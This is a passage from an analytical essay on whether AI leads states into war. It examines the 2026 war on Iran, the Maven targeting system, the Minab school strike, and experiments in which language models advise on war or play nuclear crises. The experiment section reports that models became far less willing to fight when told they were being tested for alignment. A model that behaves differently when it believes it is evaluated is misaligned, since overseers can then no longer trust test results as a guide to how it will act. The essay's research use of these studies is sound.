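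Better data could answer several of these questions. To measure AI's effect on combat, researchers would need hit rates and costs for drones with and without AI guidance, against similar targets and under similar jamming. Army units usually receive new equipment at different times, so analysts could compare units that have the guidance with those still waiting for it. To measure adoption, they would need to know how many units in each army have AI systems, how often those units train with them, and how long a new model takes to reach them. Pruet and colleagues add questions that AI companies are better placed to answer, such as how much computing power it takes to reach a militarily important ability and how fast the cost is falling.

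Even complete data of this kind would measure only strength. Testing Reed's mechanism would also require governments' estimates of their chances of winning, recorded before and after a rival adopted AI. If AI works as his argument implies, then as two rivals approach parity, their estimates should become less precise and their disputes more frequent. Most such estimates are secret and may remain so for decades.

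## Whether confidence in AI has led states to attack: the 2026 war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, a much weaker country, and American forces used AI to help choose the targets. By December the two allies had killed Iran's supreme leader but had not achieved most of their other aims. The war therefore looks like a case of a government trusting its technology and attacking without a sure route to victory, but whether it is one depends on why President Trump expected to succeed. Journalists have already reconstructed what his government expected.

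Two accounts by New York Times reporters describe the weeks before the attack, based mostly on anonymous interviews with people who knew about the discussions. *All the President's men*, by Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, was published in the first days of the war. *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026) appeared in The Irish Times in April.

### What the attackers wanted and what they got

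On 11 February Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, made his case for war in the White House Situation Room. He and his team told Trump that bombing could destroy Iran's missile programme in a few weeks and might help Iranians overthrow their government. They also said Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil and gas. American intelligence analysts assessed these claims overnight. They thought the United States could kill Iran's leaders and cripple its ability to threaten its neighbours, but they considered an uprising and a new secular government unrealistic. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, called the plans for regime change "farcical".

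Trump said regime change would be "their problem", although he had said in public that it would be the best thing that could happen. At the final meeting, on 26 February, he told his advisers that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon or be able to fire missiles at Israel and the rest of the region. Gulf News' *How Trump went to war with Iran* notes that officials kept changing their explanation of the war's objectives, which makes success harder to judge.

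The table compares the main aims with the situation in early December, as described in ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

| Aim | Expectation before the war | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kill Iran's leaders | US intelligence thought it achievable | Khamenei and other senior officials died in the opening strikes |
| End Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours | US intelligence thought it achievable | Iran still launches missiles and drones at ships and American forces |
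| Replace the government | US intelligence thought it unrealistic | The Islamic Republic remains in power |
| Keep the Strait of Hormuz open | Netanyahu thought Iran too weak to close it | Iran claims control of the strait and attacks on shipping continue |
| Prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon | Trump thought force was necessary | No final agreement |

A ceasefire followed the opening campaign, and in June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war. Vice President JD Vance and Iran's Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf then led talks that were supposed to last two months, according to AFP's *'Progress', say mediators, after Iran-US talks towards ending war* (2026). By 10 July Trump was ready to resume the war. Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) reports that Iran's talks with Qatari mediators ended in early November with new proposals but no breakthrough. A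 month later negotiations had stalled, the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than at the start.

### What the Maven Smart System does

In 2017, the Pentagon launched Project Maven, its main effort to use AI in intelligence. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data in one program. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson compares it to a Google Earth for war, with white dots that carry information about what is at each place and whether it is friendly or hostile.

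Military staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging. The system can suggest targets, help rank them, and help work out the munitions and fuel the mission needs. Anthropic's model Claude scans and summarizes documents for it. Work that once took hours or days can take minutes, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day alone, according to The Decoder. Albergotti's sources said that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites such as bases usually come from lists that Central Command, which runs American operations in the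 Middle East, has compiled over decades. Some of the 1,000 targets may therefore have already been on those lists, and Maven may have mainly sorted them.

In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defence analyst John Arquilla (2026) puts the pace of the opening weeks at about 500 targets a day, which he calculates left just under three minutes to consider each one. This assumes that a single team handled the targets one after another. If 50 teams had worked around the clock, each target could have had almost two and a half hours. The Trump administration counted 11,000 targets by the end of March, or about 340 a day, so either the pace slowed after the first weeks or Arquilla's figure includes Israeli strikes. He also reports that the Air Force wants to use AI to hit 1,000 targets an hour. At that pace, even 50 teams would have only three minutes for each.

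### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, next to a Revolutionary Guard base in the city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though other counts exceed 170. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It rejected the explanation that the missiles had hit the school by accident during an attack on the base, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*.

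The American military may have aimed at the building because its records were wrong. In March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation held the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. Reporters have since found several points at which people could have prevented it:

- In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site, but the analyst's note never reached the targeting database because the two systems did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder.
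- Officials ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes this to three sources who spoke to CNN.
- Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

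Albergotti's sources, in an article published in March, blamed people rather than AI. They thought software that compared old and new satellite images might have detected the new walls and the separate entrance, and that even an internet search could have revealed the school. But according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much.

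The two explanations are compatible. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and Maven then turned it into a recommendation that other people accepted too readily. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person who approves a recommendation without checking it offers little protection against errors. Such uncritical acceptance is automation bias, which Horowitz considers most dangerous when a technology is new.

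How much AI is to blame will remain uncertain at least until the Pentagon publishes its investigation. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, senior officials were planning to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, some American officers overrated AI after the war had begun. But the claim that AI leads states into wars requires leaders to have overrated it when they decided to attack.

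### Whether AI-aided air power failed

Arquilla argues that strategic bombing failed in Iran as it has before, and that AI did not change this. He blames the mistaken strikes on the Air Force's obsession with speed. AI appeals to the Air Force because it can sort through far more information than people can, but people then have too little time to check its results and tend to defer to it. He sees the same habit in Israel's bombing of Gaza, where a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", recommended targets.

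A defender of the campaign could reply that bombing did much of what American analysts had expected. It killed the supreme leader on the first day, and *Missing Intelligence*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, credits the attackers with "intelligence dominance". The same analysts had never expected bombing to replace the government. Air campaigns rarely toppled governments before AI, so the failure to topple Iran's is poor evidence about what AI contributes. Measuring that contribution would require knowing how many targets the United States would have hit, and how many aircraft it would have lost, without Maven. The war is also not over, and American officials say the naval blockade will soon force Iran to make concessions, although such a success would have little to do with the choice of bombing targets.

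Both sides of this argument can be right because a state can win battles without achieving the aims of the war. Suppose bombing forces a government to give way in only one war out of five when it destroys all its targets, and never otherwise. If AI raises the chance of destroying all the targets from 70% to 95%, the chance of achieving the war's aims rises only from 14% to 19%. A leader who mistakes the 95% for his chance of winning the war will overestimate that chance fivefold, even though the AI worked well.

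### Why Trump expected to win

Neither account of the decision mentions AI. This is only moderate evidence that AI played no part, because people describing a meeting may leave out the technical basis of a briefing. But both accounts describe other sources of Trump's confidence.

On 3 January American commandos had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without losing anyone. Trump saw the raid as a sign of what American forces could do in Iran, although General Dan Caine, his top military adviser, stressed that every option there would be much harder. Iran's weak response to the American bombing of its nuclear facilities in June 2025 also encouraged Trump to expect a quick war. When Caine warned that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz, Trump assumed that its government would surrender first. He answered "Because it always is" when the commentator Tucker Carlson asked how he knew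 that things would be all right.

He was also confident in the size of his forces. A week before the attack, his envoy Steve Witkoff said in a television interview that Trump was curious why Iran had not "capitulated" despite so much American sea power. By Fearon's reasoning, that refusal should have made Trump doubt his estimate of Iran. He appears to have concluded instead that Iran would never give him what he wanted.

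AI could still have contributed indirectly. Albergotti mentions reports that the military used Claude in the capture of Maduro. If Claude made that raid easier, and the raid made Trump overconfident, then AI helped to cause the war even if nobody in the Situation Room considered it. The public doesn't know how much Claude contributed to the raid, and commandos have carried out daring raids without it.

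AI may also have indirectly influenced Trump's decision to attack through the military's planning. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Trump how long the campaign would take with a given level of forces. Caine said that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap precision-guided bombs and could strike for weeks once it controlled the air. These estimates depended on how fast staff could supply targets, and therefore perhaps on Maven. Trump might have approved a campaign of several weeks but rejected one of several months. Neither account includes what the estimates assumed about AI, so there is no direct evidence for this influence.

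There is less evidence that AI made leaders expect an attack to use up few American lives or munitions. *How AI is changing the nature of war and conflict* (Dodwell, 2026) cites a warning in the Global Peace Index, an annual report on conflict, that AI is "lowering the marginal cost of lethality". But Caine told Trump that the war could cause significant American casualties and would drain stocks of munitions, especially the interceptors that shoot down missiles. Everyone at the meeting with Netanyahu understood that Iran could build missiles and drones faster and far more cheaply than the United States could replace its interceptors, and faster targeting does not make interceptors cheaper. Trump went ahead anyway, apparently because he thought the war would end before these problems mattered.

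### Other reasons for the war

The nuclear dispute explains much of the decision without reference to AI. The United States demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether and offered it free nuclear fuel for civilian use. Iran refused and proposed future enrichment levels that alarmed the American negotiators. The two accounts differ on what the negotiators then told Trump. In the earlier one, they did not think a deal was possible, which would mean the two sides' demands were too far apart. In the later one, they said they could probably negotiate something, but that it would take months. If so, Trump gave up the chance of a deal because he preferred to fight at once, and his confidence in a quick victory matters more.

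Netanyahu's argument for haste was also a case for preventive war. He said delay would let Iran produce missiles faster and shield its nuclear programme from attack. Hegseth made the same point more simply, saying that the United States would have to deal with Iran eventually and might as well do it now.

Israel's intentions added to the pressure. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told congressional leaders that Israel was determined to attack and that Iran would respond by firing at American bases no matter who struck first. On this view, the United States could not stay out of the war, so it should join the attack. Some Democrats objected that Trump was letting Netanyahu set American policy.

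Domestic politics mostly gave Trump reasons not to attack. His chief of staff worried about petrol prices before the midterm elections, and Vance warned that voters who had believed Trump's promise of no new wars would feel betrayed. But personal motives may have outweighed electoral ones. Trump had a chance to become the first president to bring down the Islamic Republic, and Iran had plotted to kill him. He also faced little opposition inside the White House. Vance was the only senior adviser who clearly opposed the war, and even he promised to support whatever Trump decided.

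The attackers chose the date because the CIA had learned that Khamenei would be at his compound in Tehran on a Saturday morning while senior officials met there. They moved the first strike to daylight to catch the group there. Like knowledge of a secret flaw in a rival's network, this intelligence would have lost its value if the United States had revealed it in the talks. But several of Trump's advisers said he had effectively decided to attack weeks earlier. Neither account credits AI with finding Khamenei.

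Better information would probably not have prevented the attack. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argues that the war did not result from an intelligence failure, since Trump's senior advisers had already rejected the core of Netanyahu's case. RUSI similarly concludes that American intelligence agencies had little influence on the White House. An accurate picture was available in February 2026, at least of the prospects for regime change, but Trump decided that it did not matter. This weakens the hope that AI will prevent wars by giving governments a more accurate picture of their rivals.

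### A war between unequals

If Reed is right, governments should have been less uncertain about this war than about almost any other, because the two sides were so unequal in strength. This seems true of the air war. Neither account suggests that anyone in Washington doubted that American and Israeli aircraft could reach their targets.

The doubts were about how much punishment Iran would accept and how much harm it could do in return. Vance told associates that no amount of military insight could predict how the regime would retaliate when its survival was at stake. The CIA found so many variables that it could not say with confidence what would follow Khamenei's death. In the one-demand model, uncertainty about how much harm the defender will bear rather than concede can cause a war at any balance of strength. A government that believes it would not survive surrender will endure harm that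 would persuade others to settle. The war on Iran fits that model better than an explanation based on hidden strength. AI that counts launchers and finds commanders does little to measure how much harm a government is willing to endure.

In this war, a large advantage in strength, visible to both sides, was not enough to produce a deal. One war cannot refute Reed's claim, which is about how often wars happen between different kinds of states. If AI misleads governments mainly about who would win a battle, its effect should be easiest to see in crises between near-equals, where a small error can change the expected winner.

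### Russia's decision in 2022

Russia made a similar mistake in 2022, although it had no advantage in AI that could have misled it. It sent columns of troops towards Kyiv, expecting Ukraine's government to fall soon, and on the second day of the invasion President Putin publicly urged Ukrainian soldiers to overthrow their government. The government stayed, the army fought, and Russian forces withdrew from the area around Kyiv after about five weeks. Drones later became central to the war, but they had no part in this miscalculation.

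Russia in Ukraine and the United States in Iran were each much the larger power, and each had recently had an easy success. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 almost without fighting, and the United States had captured Maduro. Both expected a hostile government to collapse or give in once the attack began. Leaders can evidently make this mistake without AI, so the use of AI in Iran is not in itself a reason to think that AI caused the mistake there.

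The two cases also involved different mistakes. In 2022 most Western analysts shared Russia's belief that it would win, so the misjudgement concerned military strength. In 2026 American analysts were right about what bombing could not do, but the president discounted their doubts. This difference matters for the theory because more accurate estimates might have deterred Russia, if Putin had believed them, while Washington already had such estimates.

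### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the briefings Trump received on 18 and 26 February, including the planners' estimates of how many targets they could strike each day, how long the campaign would last and what it would cost. If the planners had prepared one plan with Maven and a slower one without it, and Trump would have approved only the first, AI was a cause of the war. If plans from before Maven gave much the same estimates, AI probably was not a cause.

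The intelligence assessment of 12 February would show why analysts thought the United States could cripple Iran's armed forces, and whether they counted on AI to do it. Netanyahu may have relied on Israeli targeting systems when he promised in his presentation to destroy the missile programme in a few weeks. Congress could also put the people who attended these meetings under oath and ask whether anyone mentioned AI and whether it changed anyone's mind. The Pentagon's report on Minab would help less, because it concerns how officers used Maven after Trump had given the order.

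Answering the other half of the question would require Iranian records. These could show whether Iran's leaders knew how quickly the United States could now find targets, or had prepared for the slower bombing they had seen before. Four Iranian officials said that their government considered a daylight attack unlikely, which is why its leaders met above ground that morning. They misjudged the timing of the attack, but that does not show how much they expected to lose in a long war, or whether they would have conceded more in Geneva if they had expected to lose more.

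## What AI models advise when victory is uncertain

Neither account of Trump's decision mentions anyone asking an AI system whether to attack Iran. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, expect AI to play a more direct part in such decisions soon. Automated defences could start a war by reacting on their own, or AI systems could give leaders forecasts and recommendations but leave the decision to them. If leaders ask for such advice, the odds at which a model recommends fighting will matter. If an attack had a 40% chance of success, advice against it might restrain a reckless leader, while advice to go ahead might encourage a hesitant one.

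### How much the chance of success matters

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, play a leader deciding on a military intervention. The five scenarios included a campaign to topple a government suspected of building weapons of mass destruction and a landing on a self-governing island. Each scenario ended with seven facts, such as the chance of a quick victory, each with two possible values. Combining these values across the scenarios produced 640 descriptions, and the model answered each one 100 times on a scale from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

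The average answer was 35. Raising the chance of victory from at most 30% to at least 70% added 23 points, and raising public support from 25% to 65% added 26. Universal international condemnation lowered the answer by 9 points, and heavy military losses, civilian deaths and economic damage each lowered it by 6 to 8. The average scores below are derived from the published results.

| Public support for the war | Victory unlikely (30% or less) | Victory likely (70% or more) |
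|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | 30 |
| 65% | 32 | 63 |

GPT-4o-mini leaned towards recommending war only when victory was likely and the war was popular.

There is little evidence for Chupilkin's claim that the results are remarkably consistent across models. He tested four other models on only one scenario, a war over a sphere of influence. In that scenario, likely victory added 25 points to GPT-4o-mini's answer, but only 9 to Gemini 2.0 Flash's, 4 to Claude Haiku 3's and 2 to GPT-4o's. It lowered Claude Sonnet 3.5's answer by 8 points. GPT-4o's average score was only 2, so it opposed the war almost regardless of the facts.

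A later experiment gives better evidence about current models. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models from 13 developers about a full-scale war to change another government's policy. He varied five facts and repeated each combination ten times. The average willingness to fight was 21 out of 100. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models, and civilian deaths on the other three.

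This sensitivity to the odds makes a model a safer adviser only if the odds it receives are accurate. In both experiments, analysts gave the models the chance of success as a fact, and the models had no way to check it. If two rival governments each told a model that their own side had a 70% chance of winning, both could receive encouraging advice that reflected their mutual optimism, even though the two estimates can't both be right.

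Neither experiment found the odds at which a model starts to favour war, because both tested only a low and a high chance of success. Most wars with uncertain outcomes fall in between. Raising the stated odds in steps of ten percentage points, with everything else fixed, would locate each model's threshold.

### Rising and declining powers in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play out whole crises against each other in 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War rivals, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.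 The action did not have to match the announcement. The player who escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

Every turn, the players saw their shares of the two sides' total conventional and nuclear power, for example 39% and 57%. They therefore had little reason to disagree about who was stronger, but they still misjudged what the other side was willing to do. On the last turn of one game, Gemini counted on its nuclear superiority and wrongly predicted a conventional attack, a mistake that better information about strength would not have corrected. GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes, which one of the game's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war.

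Two of the seven scenarios involved a rising power and a declining one. The prompt told the rising power that this was its moment to challenge the established order, and told the declining power that appearing weak would speed up its decline. Payne reports that players in all these games argued that they had to act before the balance shifted and their window of opportunity closed.

The prompts may have produced what looks like strong support for the theory of preventive war. Claude, playing the rising power, wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Under the theory, a rising power also has a reason to wait, since it will be stronger later. Waiting would not have helped in this game, because forces could shrink through combat but the rising side's forces could not grow. The players were responding to a shift in power that the scenario described but the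 rules did not produce. These games were also only some of the nine that Payne ran without a deadline.

*The Prompt War* tested the same idea more directly by changing only whether the window of opportunity was closing. On average, a closing window raised GPT-4o-mini's willingness to invade by about one point. It raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's by 19 points in the only scenario tested with that model. A closing window may therefore appear in a model's reasoning without much affecting its advice, though it could affect newer models more.

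Deadlines had a clearer effect in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. Its typical peak of escalation also rose, from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening to destroy cities. On the last turn of a contest over minerals that it was losing, it used a nuclear weapon because the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". This is the closest any of the experiments comes to a war without certain victory, because GPT-5.2 took a dangerous gamble when peace offered only a loss. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

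No player chose one of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. These results are weaker evidence of how a model would advise a government than they seem, because the players could not agree to divide the territory and one side's gain was always the other's loss. Nuclear strikes also weakened the armed forces without otherwise reducing the value of winning, so the score left out most of the losses that give real states a reason to settle.

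### How wording, country and model change the advice

In his experiment with 20 models, Chupilkin asked every question a second time with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. The average willingness to fight fell from 21 to 7, and it fell for every model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it dropped from 27 to almost zero. The chance of success also had less influence on the answers, and civilian deaths became the largest factor for 12 of the models. A government that told a model it was being tested would expect more restraint than it might get in a real crisis.

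Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran a much larger test. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war between states. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

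The models differed widely in the escalation scenarios. ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 8% of the time and GLM 23%. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model chose actual use in less than 2% of its answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference may be partly appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear choices by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

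A model's answer often changed when the same question was repeated with the options in a different order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A leader who wants a particular recommendation could exploit this by asking repeatedly. If a model recommends an attack 20% of the time, asking five times gives a 67% chance of at least one such recommendation.

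Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, found that framing also matters in a dispute between allies. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. In the English-language games, 10.7% of moves escalated the dispute when the prompt was neutral, compared with 28.6% when it stressed possible American coercion. Every model escalated more with the second prompt, though Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed. Escalation included tariffs and angry statements as well as military moves, so it was often far from war.

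The rate was 10.9% with a prompt that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. Adl and Williams conclude that legal arguments can offset the effect of coercion. But the legal prompt was used in place of the coercion prompt, and its rate was almost the same as the neutral prompt's. To show that law restrains a model under pressure, they would need to compare prompts that mention coercion with and without the legal argument. The data also have a serious flaw, because a program standing in for the real models generated about a third of the archived games, including 317 of the 2,572 in English.

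### Comparisons with human players

Early experiments suggested that models were more warlike than people. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes wargames from 2024 in which Rivera and colleagues had models lead eight countries through a 14-day crisis. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, and the one that escalated most was the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario.

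A newer study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), gave six models the same briefings and choices as students at American universities. The four simulations dealt with the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. In the first round, the models matched the students' choices 25–54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, which the wildfire simulation did not have, the range fell to 16–33%. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' 17–33% of the time.

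Despite the low agreement, the students' choices were about as severe as a typical model's, and both groups chose more severe actions in the second round. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal to concede in Payne's games. The tasks may explain this difference, since the students' simulations offered economic and diplomatic measures and did not reward taking territory. Students are a weak substitute for officials, and neither the students nor the models had to decide whether to start a war at given odds.

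### How officials might use the advice

In most of these experiments the model plays a leader, often against other models, and loses nothing if its country is destroyed. A model used in practice would instead advise people who have their own information and reasons for fighting, and its influence would depend on whether they listened.

Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will accept advice from language models too readily. The models' fluent answers may look like the product of careful moral judgement, which could worsen automation bias. Leaders might also welcome the chance to shift responsibility for a hard decision to a machine. These concerns rest on argument rather than experiment, but they are consistent with reports that some American officers trusted Maven's recommendations too much in Iran.

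Presidents may behave differently from targeting officers. Trump attacked Iran despite his intelligence agencies' doubts, and he might also have dismissed a similar assessment from a model. If leaders dismiss advice they dislike, AI advice would have the most effect when it agreed with what they already wanted. Their staff could make agreement more likely through the facts and wording they put in the prompt.

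### An experiment that would test the claim

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) changed one feature of a conflict at a time. In the basic game, two models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. Four models played 320 games, 80 for each version. War broke out in 65% of the basic games. The rate rose to 81% with three players and to 100% when the players knew the game was set to last exactly ten rounds, but fell to 43% when they could send each other messages. Chupilkin says similar experiments could also examine private information and shifting power, among other features.

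To test the claim about AI and the balance of power, researchers could have two models bargain over a prize worth 100, where war would subtract 15 from each side's payoff. The true odds of victory would vary from game to game. The researchers would then change only the information given to the models.

| What the players know | Wars to expect |
|---|---|
| Both know the exact odds, which are close to even | None |
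| Each has its own estimate, wrong by up to 10 points | None |
| Each has its own estimate, wrong by up to 20 points | 3% |
| Each has its own estimate, wrong by up to 30 points | 12.5% |
| Both know the exact odds, and that one side will soon be stronger | Only if the shift is large enough |

The percentages were calculated for players who take their own estimates at face value and settle whenever a deal is possible. A higher rate would suggest that the models were overconfident or bad at bargaining. A lower rate would suggest that they treated a rival's refusal as a sign of strength, as Fearon thought rational leaders should. Reliably distinguishing 3% from 12.5% would take about 125 games of each kind, which would cost little to run with models. The researchers should also repeat the games without mentioning war or testing, to see how much of the restraint comes from the wording.

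Such an experiment would show only how models respond to uncertainty. To test how their advice affects government decisions, researchers could give officials a crisis briefing and randomly assign half of them an AI recommendation as well. If they varied the stated chance of victory, they could measure whether the recommendation made officials willing to fight at worse odds. Giving some officials the same recommendation from a human analyst would show whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine.
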